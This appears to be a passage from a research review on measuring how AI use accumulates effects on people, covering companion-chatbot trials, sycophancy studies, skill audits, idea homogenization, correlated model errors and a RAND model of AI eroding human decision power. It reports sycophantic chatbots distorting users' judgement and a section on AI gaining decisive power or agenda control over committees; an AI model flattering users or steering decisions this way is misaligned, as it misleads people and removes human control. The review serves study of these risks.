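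Loneliness also fell slightly across all the groups, but the trial had no group without a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over a week in the control group too, so some of the decline may come from taking part in a study. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatbot use with three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with other people, whereas one would expect a weaker desire if the chatbot were replacing human contact.

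In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial they ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and sociable, by directly adjusting its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

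People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Distress at conversations ending, a sign of attachment, was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to it. None of this measurably improved or harmed people's emotional or social health.

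The team classed 23.0% of people as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter of people would fit that description if both ratings had changed at random, so the total is weak evidence of dependency. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fitted the description.

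The trial's closest measure of epistemic dependence is what the team calls reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Warm versions of the AI raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and that gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A cumulative effect should produce a growing gap like this, but someone who carefully checks good advice before following it would also score high on reliance.

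After a month with a warm version, people were also more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious, by 4.9 points. A single conversation had no clear effect, so a one-session test would have missed this change. The change isn't dependence either, because a person's beliefs can shift without them becoming unable to judge for themselves.

### Sycophantic advice

Experiments on sycophancy measure people's judgement more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version. This shows distorted judgement after one conversation, but not whether the distortion grows over time.

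In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

People in the sycophantic group were more inclined than those in the neutral group to take their problems to the AI, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The two groups did not differ in intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

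The shift in where people turn for advice is a plausible early step towards epistemic dependence, since people sometimes learn from friends that a chatbot has misled them. But people who ask a chatbot first may still check what it says, and the trial found no effect on its best measure of open-mindedness. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than neutral AI did. Ibrahim and colleagues note that earlier studies compared sycophantic AI with ordinary or challenging versions, so some of the harm in those studies may come from the absence of pushback rather than from flattery.

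### What goes wrong in long trials

The longer a trial lasts, the more people leave it. If the people the AI affected most are the ones who leave, those who remain will make the group look healthier than it is. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not finish. A rough calculation suggests that dropout doesn't account for the difference in social satisfaction between the sycophantic and neutral groups. If the neutral group's average is right, the people who left the sycophantic group would have had to average about 6.7 out of 7 to close the gap. A similar calculation could not rule out dropout as the explanation in a trial that lost 40% of its participants.

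Taking a test repeatedly also improves people's scores. If practice adds five points and AI use takes five away, AI users' scores will stay the same, and the loss will only be visible in comparison with a control group that takes the same tests without using AI. But in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI even though they were told not to, and a stricter warning in the second pilot only reduced this to 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and recorded everyone's screens. Keeping a control group away from AI would be far harder over a year of ordinary work.

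AI models also change over time. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Using one fixed model makes the groups comparable, but the results describe a product that many people have stopped using. If researchers let the model update, a change in people's skills could come from the new version. One way around this is to compare kinds of help instead of models. For example, a trial could compare an AI that gives the answer at once with one that asks for the user's attempt first, since developers will still face that choice with next year's model.

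No randomised trial appears to have followed people's skills or beliefs for years. The large chatbot trials lasted three or four weeks, so nobody knows whether their effects would grow, level off or fade. The longer studies of skill, in Norway, China and the American cancer clinics, had no randomly assigned group without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that nobody has shown AI eroding skills across a population, and that existing measurements can't determine whether it does.

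### A trial that an auditor could run

A hospital group about to introduce software for reading tissue slides could answer much of this question for its own pathologists, but an auditor would need to start before the software arrives.

| When | What the auditor does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two months and one month before | Tests everyone without AI on slides with known diagnoses | Starting skill, once people are used to the test |
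| Start | Randomly assigns people to see the AI's answer at once, to see it only after giving their own, or to work without it | Whether the AI, or the way it helps, causes any later difference |
| Every three months for a year | Tests everyone without AI, then on practice slides where some of the AI's advice is wrong | Unaided skill, and whether people catch the AI's mistakes |
| The following two months | Withdraws the AI from everyone, gives a random half refresher training, and tests at the start, middle and end | Whether lost skill returns, and whether it takes training |

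The hospital would find it hard to justify withholding cancer-detection software from a third of its pathologists if their patients went without it too. It could avoid this by having a second doctor use the AI to check every slide before the report goes out. The pathologists in the group without AI would still work unaided, and the same check would protect patients during the final two months.

The trial needs to randomize and analyze trainees and experienced pathologists separately. For experienced staff, the auditor would check whether scores fall from their starting level among those using AI but not in the group without it. Trainees' scores will probably rise in every group, so the comparison with the group without AI matters most for them.

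As with planted errors, the wrong advice should be fairly rare and should consist of mistakes the software actually makes. The auditor should score how often people reject wrong advice separately from how often they accept correct advice, as in studies of appropriate reliance. Some slides should also lack enough information for a diagnosis. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) treats withholding judgement as the right answer when the evidence doesn't support a claim, such as the claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise when the only trial tested trained athletes. A pathologist who accepts the AI's confident diagnosis of one of these uninformative slides has stopped judging the evidence, even if the diagnosis is correct.

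If scores recover within days of losing the AI, people were probably just out of the habit of looking carefully. If only the retrained half recovers, the skill had faded and the hospital should schedule regular practice. If neither half recovers after two months, the problem is much more serious, although two months may be too short to show that the loss is permanent.

If people consent, the auditor could also link their test results to records of how they used the software, as Fan recommends. This would show whether those who lost the most skill were the ones who opened the AI's answer first or the ones who used it most. The auditor should keep testing people who stop using the software or change jobs, and pay them for their time if necessary. One hospital group may have too few pathologists to detect a small loss, so it would be better for several groups to use the same test.

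Researchers could also adapt the trial to study beliefs by replacing the slides with claims about health or the news, and the software with people's usual chatbot. The tests would need new claims on topics that people hadn't discussed with the chatbot, because someone who remembers its answer may seem to be judging the claim independently.

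## Measuring effects on shared knowledge and collective decisions

The hospital trial would test pathologists one at a time, so it could miss harms that appear only in a group. A chatbot might help every student in a class write a better essay while leading most of them to the same argument. Similarly, if two doctors use the same software, the second is likely to repeat the first's mistake. A second opinion then protects the patient less, even if both doctors are more accurate than they used to be. To detect these harms, researchers have to compare people's work with other people's, as well as with the right answer.

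### How researchers compute similarity

A type of language model called an encoder turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, researchers calculate:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (size of a × size of b)

The size of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose three students write essays with the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each with a size of 1. The three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, an average of 0.79. If the third student takes a chatbot's advice and the revised essay has the same embedding as the second student's, the average rises to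 0.87.

Average similarity can also rise for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as longer texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to various lengths. With one widely used encoder, the average similarity was 0.904 when they kept the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. Liu had previously reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but that change was only an eighth as large as the one produced by length. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the new data still reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals.

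Comparing only texts of similar length largely solves this problem. The choice of encoder matters too. Random pairs of comments from these forums had an average similarity of 0.92 with one encoder and 0.11 with another, so a score of 0.8 means little without knowing how unrelated texts score with the same encoder.

### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on variety, Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024). Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

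Compared with stories by people writing alone, stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness. Usefulness included whether a publisher might want the story. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. On a 100-point version of cosine similarity, stories were 0.87 points closer to their group's average when writers could get one idea, and 0.72 points closer when they could get five. For scale, the similarity scores of people writing alone spanned only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the overall result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

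The result has held up fairly well. Liu and Shu repeated the one-idea comparison with three encoders, and the stories written with AI were more alike with all three. Those stories were also 10–17% longer. When Liu and Shu adjusted for length with the encoder most sensitive to it, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). One standard method of cleaning up embeddings reversed the result, which they attribute to a flaw in the method.

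AI's effect on the variety of a group's ideas seems to depend on who supplies them. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a preregistered experiment published in 2026, people wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that refined their own ideas. The group's metaphors became less varied when the AI supplied ideas, but not when it refined people's own. A company that counts only how many people write with AI would miss this distinction.

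It also matters whether people's style or their ideas have become more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made people's style more uniform but left the core content the same. Some people will regret the loss of individual style, but it threatens independent thinking much less than a loss of ideas would.

### Similar answers from different models

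A population that uses several chatbots may still lose variety in its ideas, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

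Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores need a better baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and some vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

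Counting ideas gives a result that is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each of 750 metaphors about time, from 15 newer models, compared time to. They then calculated:

effective number of ideas = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

where p is each idea's share of the total. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one idea has 85% of the total and three others have 5% each, the effective number is only 1.8. The models' answers had an effective number of 1.86 once the team left out those that offered a menu of several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of all the answers.

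That is very little variety, but human answers might also vary little, because people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human sample in a small pilot but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. A baseline of unassisted human writing may already be hard to find.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay. Both compare people working alone with AI working alone, but most students probably combine their own work with AI's.

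### Shared mistakes

A lack of variety is more dangerous when the answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, as were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

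Suppose a hospital asks three AI systems the same yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer. Each system is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third systems add nothing. Shared mistakes are also a problem for companies that use one AI to review another's code. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

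The 60% figure probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people might agree on them too. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case two models could both be right and be counted as making the same error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier. A developer could repeat the test on current models, using questions that experts have rechecked, and give the same questions to a group of people for comparison.

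Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would have rejected them too. The harm is to good applicants whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason, so an auditor would need to know who was suitable. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that applicants can benefit on average when firms use the same model, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from.

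### Whether science is narrowing

Science is a good place to look for a loss of variety because published papers are archived. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). They computed an embedding for each paper and measured how widely the embeddings in batches of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that didn't, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less in research that used AI. But researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, so each of them had a good reason to keep using it.

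This is weak evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole, because papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total. Hao and colleagues also found that AI research clusters in areas with plentiful data. If scientists in those areas were simply more likely to adopt AI, the range might have been narrower even without it. Most of the AI methods in the study also predate chatbots, which could affect scientists' choice of topic in different ways.

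*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in whole fields, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it calculated the average Jensen-Shannon distance between pairs of papers, which compares how often each term appears and runs from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the papers have no terms in common. The average barely changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT, as researchers concentrated on topics such as deep learning.

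Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge sharply after 2022. But much of this came from standard passages on licensing, data sharing and author contributions, which more journals had begun to include. Once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to those in physics and mathematics. If they hadn't checked which terms the papers shared, they could easily have mistaken a change in formatting for an effect of AI.

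An average across a whole field could still hide narrowing in one specialty, and many papers from 2025 began before their authors used AI much. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel on average. That is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, since papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still concentrate on the same few topics. So far, there is little sign that language models have reduced the range of topics that scientists study.

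### Knowledge that people stop sharing

A programmer with a strange error message used to post a question on a public website, where the answer might help thousands of others over the next decade. If a chatbot answers the question privately, only that programmer sees the answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could reduce the general knowledge a community shares. In the model, people make good decisions by combining this general knowledge with knowledge of their own situation. What they learn for themselves also adds to the general knowledge, which shrinks when very accurate AI gives them less reason to learn.

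According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the work, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but highly accurate AI makes them worse off. The model also has a tipping point, because sustaining shared knowledge takes continuing human effort. The result is theoretical, and it would matter less if AI systems added enough public knowledge of their own.

The best evidence of a decline comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites. They compared it with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected all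 these sites, but not those specific to Stack Overflow, such as its moderation rules or layoffs at American technology companies.

Losing a post also doesn't always mean losing knowledge, because many questions repeat old ones. But the team found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, which suggests that the lost posts weren't only beginners' questions. The share of new problems that get a public answer would be a better indicator. For example, an auditor could sample bugs in recently released software and check how many have a published solution after three months.

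Results from other sites are more mixed. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites, not including Stack Overflow. The monthly number of answers on the philosophy site had doubled compared with 2021–22. On two technical sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, from 103 to 109 words on one and from 95 to 110 on the other. This explained all of an apparent large increase in how similar the answers were to each other.

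The available figures for Wikipedia cover readers better than contributors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had recently been about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It pointed to search engines that answer questions directly, often with AI, and to younger people looking for information on video sites. It had also just improved how it distinguishes bots from people, which makes comparisons harder. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, since people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. The number of active editors and the time they take to fix errors would be more direct measures of contribution.

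*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns of a feedback loop that narrows the knowledge available to both people and AI systems. Public answers written by people are also training material for future models. If people stop writing them, models may have less human knowledge to learn from, and people who rely on those models would have fewer other places to look for answers.

### RAND's model of collective decisions

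Groups need shared knowledge to make decisions. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that people could also lose their part in those decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to track this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

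A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would end that power. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members are a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three would be enough. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are people.

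They also describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For instance, if the committee shrank from five people to three, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three members to two, and their number would fall from ten to three. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. Under AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options people can choose from.

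The table shows AI enfranchisement in the committee of five, as it replaces its members with AI systems one at a time.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

With two AI members, the three remaining people can still decide without them, but only if all three agree. After the committee replaces a third person, the AI systems can decide on their own, and the remaining people need the support of at least one of them. The number of minimal coalitions stays at ten throughout, each with three members. An auditor who tracked only their number and size would see no change even after the last person had left, so the auditor also needs to track which members are people and which are AI systems in each coalition.

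The voting rule also matters. If the committee needs four votes out of five, two AI members are enough to prevent people from deciding alone, but AI systems would need four seats to decide without any human support. With two or three AI members, each side can block the other, so people can still reject a proposal but cannot pass one without AI support.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition has only one member, social choice theorists call the member a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) explains. On its own, this description is an imperfect warning sign. A committee of five AI systems that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it doesn't fit the description, even though no person has any say. (If all five were copies of one model and made the same judgements, they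 would in effect be a single member.) A human committee that requires unanimity does fit, because its only minimal coalition is the whole committee, but each person on it has a veto.

Boudreaux argues in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people may be unable to reverse such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from many institutions at once would be costly. But whether the committee of five can recover depends largely on who appoints its members. If a human board can replace all the AI systems next week, the loss is easy to reverse. An auditor should therefore also apply the same metrics to the people or systems that set the rules.

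### Votes, influence and the agenda

Five people who always adopt an AI's recommendation still form ten all-human coalitions, so the composition metric would miss the AI's influence. The metric would also record a transfer of power to AI if three AI members of a committee voted exactly as one manager instructed, even though the manager would control the committee. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument consider that kind of concentration of human power the more likely danger.

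*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI members' influence on a group can differ from their share of its membership. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape. In each round, members worked in random pairs, saw their partner's description and tried to make their own more similar to it. The share of AI members ranged from none to 75%.

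Groups with three AI members agreed more closely than all-human groups did. Agreement fell in groups with eight or twelve AI members and recovered in groups with 18, but those groups settled on the AI members' way of describing the shape. Groups led by humans used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by AI used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The people in groups with 18 AI members went along with the final description but were less satisfied with it than people in groups with three.

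Chen and colleagues also traced who had first spread the words the group settled on. They adjusted for the number of AI and human members, so a score of 50% means an AI member had as much influence as a human one. The AI members' score was 60.7% when they made up a third of the group. When they made up 75%, their score for the underlying concepts was 100%. The AI members had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than the humans did. A weaker model had less influence.

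The task was artificial, all the AI members came from one family of models, and nobody had a stake in how the group described a shape. People might resist more when deciding on a budget or a prison sentence. Still, the number of AI members would have been a poor estimate of their influence in these groups. An auditor could measure influence more directly by giving a real committee practice cases, varying the AI's recommendation at random, and recording how often the decision changes with it.

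Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose an AI system cuts 200 job applicants to a shortlist of five, and an all-human committee chooses one without seeing the other 195. Boudreaux calls this kind of control "practically invisible" because people don't know which options are missing.

A system that sets the order of votes can even control the outcome while hiding nothing and keeping every vote fair. Suppose three committee members rank three plans as follows: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they vote on A against B first and then put the winner against C, the committee chooses C. If they start with B against C, it chooses A, and if they start with A against C, it chooses B.

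An organisation could test for agenda control by taking a random sample of decisions and having someone draw up a second shortlist from the full set of options without using the AI. The committee would then choose from both lists combined, without knowing who proposed what. If it often picks an option that the AI left out, the AI's shortlists are changing its decisions. This wouldn't show that the AI's choices are bad or that it is changing decisions on purpose, since two competent people would also draw up different shortlists. The organisation should therefore also measure how often people's shortlists differ. The test is less useful if everyone who could draw up the second list relies on the same AI.

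Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Override rates have the same weakness as approval rates, because people should override a better system less often. The range of decisions that AI handles is easier to interpret, and most organisations could list those decisions today. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how new models affect human decision-making.

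### Economic indicators

Nobody can audit every committee, so researchers also look for economic signs of how much people still take part. Anthropic's Economic Index reports track whether people use Claude to automate tasks or to help with them. A 2026 edition rates how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About a third of the gap arose because people used Claude Code for different tasks, and the rest because they delegated more on the same tasks. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and Cowork products but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

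These figures are good evidence that people delegate more when a product makes it easy, but weaker evidence of who is in control. Someone who sends one prompt may have spent a week planning the post and may rewrite it afterwards, and someone who exchanges 13 messages may accept every suggestion. In conversations about the work of better-paid occupations, Claude produced more per turn, but users also took about 1.5 times as many turns. Anthropic considers this closer to assistance than to replacement. That's reasonable, although complicated tasks would need more turns even if the user contributed little to each one.

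The index also can't measure how much of the economy still depends on people, because it covers only Claude and doesn't show how much work people do without AI. Anthropic linked the usage data to a survey of about 9,700 regular users and found that those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But around 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. People who lost jobs to automation may also have stopped using Claude for work, which would make them less likely to appear in the sample.

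The share of national income that goes to wages covers the whole economy, and it should fall if employers need people less. But trade, interest rates and union power also affect it, so a fall would not show that AI was responsible. A stable share would not show that people were still in charge either, because a company could pay its staff well to approve decisions they no longer understand. National statistics offices could use their annual business surveys to ask which hiring, lending and pricing decisions companies leave entirely to software, and whether anyone at the company could still make those decisions if the software failed.

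## Adding up small effects and showing what caused them

Many published figures on AI use count conversations, so they don't show how many people may be harmed. *Who's in Charge?* estimated that 0.076% of conversations carry a severe risk of one kind of distortion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 risky ones daily. Those could come from 76,000 people who each had one, or from a much smaller group who have several every day.

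### From conversations to people

If every conversation carried the same independent risk, a person's chance of having at least one risky conversation out of n would be:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.00076)ⁿ

For someone with 1,000 conversations, this is about 53%. In a group of 1,000 such people, roughly 530 would have at least one risky conversation, but only about one person would have five or more. Alternatively, the group's 760 risky conversations could all belong to ten vulnerable people with 76 each, and the other 990 would have none. The rate per conversation is 0.076% either way. If the risk is spread evenly, the developer should improve how the model behaves with everyone. If it is concentrated, ten people may be in serious trouble, and they would hardly show up in an average across all users.

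OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment allow a rough estimate of how many flagged messages each flagged user had, because the company counted both messages (0.03%) and weekly users (0.15%). According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, more than 700 million people a week were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 25 messages per person per week. If flagged messages were spread independently across users, about 0.75% of users would have sent at least one. The actual figure of 0.15% is a fifth of that, so each flagged user had about five flagged messages. The same calculation for signs of psychosis or mania gives between three and four messages per flagged user.

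So the risk is concentrated, but this check can't show whether the same people stay at risk, because five flagged messages could come from a single bad evening. The share of users affected over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same users are flagged every week, to about 7.5%, if different users are flagged each week.

A developer can look for cumulative effects by counting how often each account's conversations are labelled for signs such as affection or dependence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, did this for about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Software labelled the conversations and linked the labels to account identifiers, without anyone reading the conversations. Most labels appeared in fewer than 1% of most users' conversations, but they appeared regularly for the top tenth of users and in more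 than half of conversations for a few people. Most users' rates stayed flat or fell over time, while a small group's rose.

These were unusually heavy users, so the results don't give a rate for the public, but they do show that counting flags per person is feasible. A developer could publish the share of accounts with no flagged conversations in 90 days, with one, with two to five, and with more than five. Repeated flags are also stronger evidence than single ones. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations at random, only about one in 60,000 people with 300 harmless conversations would get five false flags. But in practice, false flags would also cluster on certain people, such as a novelist who writes about delusional characters.

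### Measuring exposure

To find out whether more AI use does more harm, researchers need to define what counts as more use. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) borrows from environmental health, where scientists study how small amounts of lead or air pollution add up, and proposes five dimensions of exposure to AI. The table applies these dimensions to a student.

| Dimension | What a researcher could record |
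|---|---|
| Frequency | How many days a week she uses AI |
| Duration | How long each session lasts, and how many years she has used AI |
| Intensity | How strongly the products adapt to her and try to keep her engaged |
| Diversity of systems | How many AI products she uses, such as a chatbot, a writing assistant and a video feed |
| Developmental timing | How old she was when she started |

The list is a good start, but it leaves out what she uses AI for. An hour of being quizzed on chemistry is a different exposure from an hour of copying answers. Purposes also change over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%, a change that a record of hours would not show.

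Personalisation is a further complication. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that a chatbot that adapts to its user isn't a fixed treatment. After hundreds of exchanges, two people assigned to the same product may be using systems that behave quite differently. Researchers should therefore record the model version and memory settings as well as how long each person used the chatbot.

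Once researchers have defined exposure, they can plot a dose-response curve, which shows how much harm occurs at each level of exposure. The curve can peak in the middle. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the moderately warm chatbot produced the most attachment, so comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have underestimated the effect of a typical product.

### Why effects may not simply add up

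Šucha distinguishes three ways that exposures could combine. In additive accumulation, the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. In synergistic accumulation, exposures amplify each other, so the total is larger than the sum. In threshold accumulation, little happens until exposure reaches a critical level.

Kirk and colleagues' results allow a small test of synergy. Compared with a cold chatbot, a warm one increased the share of people showing possible signs of dependency by 4.3 percentage points (one extra person in 23). Discussing emotional topics instead of politics had an effect of the same size. If the two effects add, people with both exposures should show an increase of about 8.7 points. The trial found an increase of 9.1 points (one extra person in 11), so there was no clear synergy, though the margin of error is wide and the measure of dependency was weak.

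Effects can also change over time. In the invented example below, people take a 100-point test of unaided skill, and AI use lowers their scores in one of four ways.

| Pattern | Points lost after 4 weeks | Points lost after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: AI use takes 0.1 points a week | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| Adaptation: the same, but people recover a tenth of their earlier loss each week | 0.34 | 1.0 |
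| Feedback: the same as steady, but the earlier loss also grows by 2% a week | 0.41 | 9.0 |
| Tipping point: no loss for 26 weeks, then 0.4 points a week | 0 | 10.4 |

A four-week trial could not distinguish steady loss from adaptation or feedback, and it would show no harm in the tipping-point case. Šucha suggests simulating populations of artificial people to predict long-term effects without waiting for them. But researchers would have to choose one of these patterns before running the simulation, and that choice would largely determine the prediction.

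There is some evidence of both adaptation and feedback. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the extra appeal of warm chatbots faded with use. But a month of using one increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no clear effect. People who want more AI companionship will presumably expose themselves to more of it. *Who's in Charge?* describes a slower kind of feedback, in which acting on a false belief changes a person's circumstances to match it. For example, a man who wrongly concludes that his friends are plotting against him may soon lose friends who could have told him he was wrong.

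Risk can also change within a conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots' replies to simulated users became more concerning on average as conversations went on. Some conversations escalated early, some gradually and some hardly at all, while in others the replies got worse and then improved. Multiplying the risk of the first reply by the number of replies would therefore misestimate the total risk of most of these conversations.

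### Why causes are hard to identify

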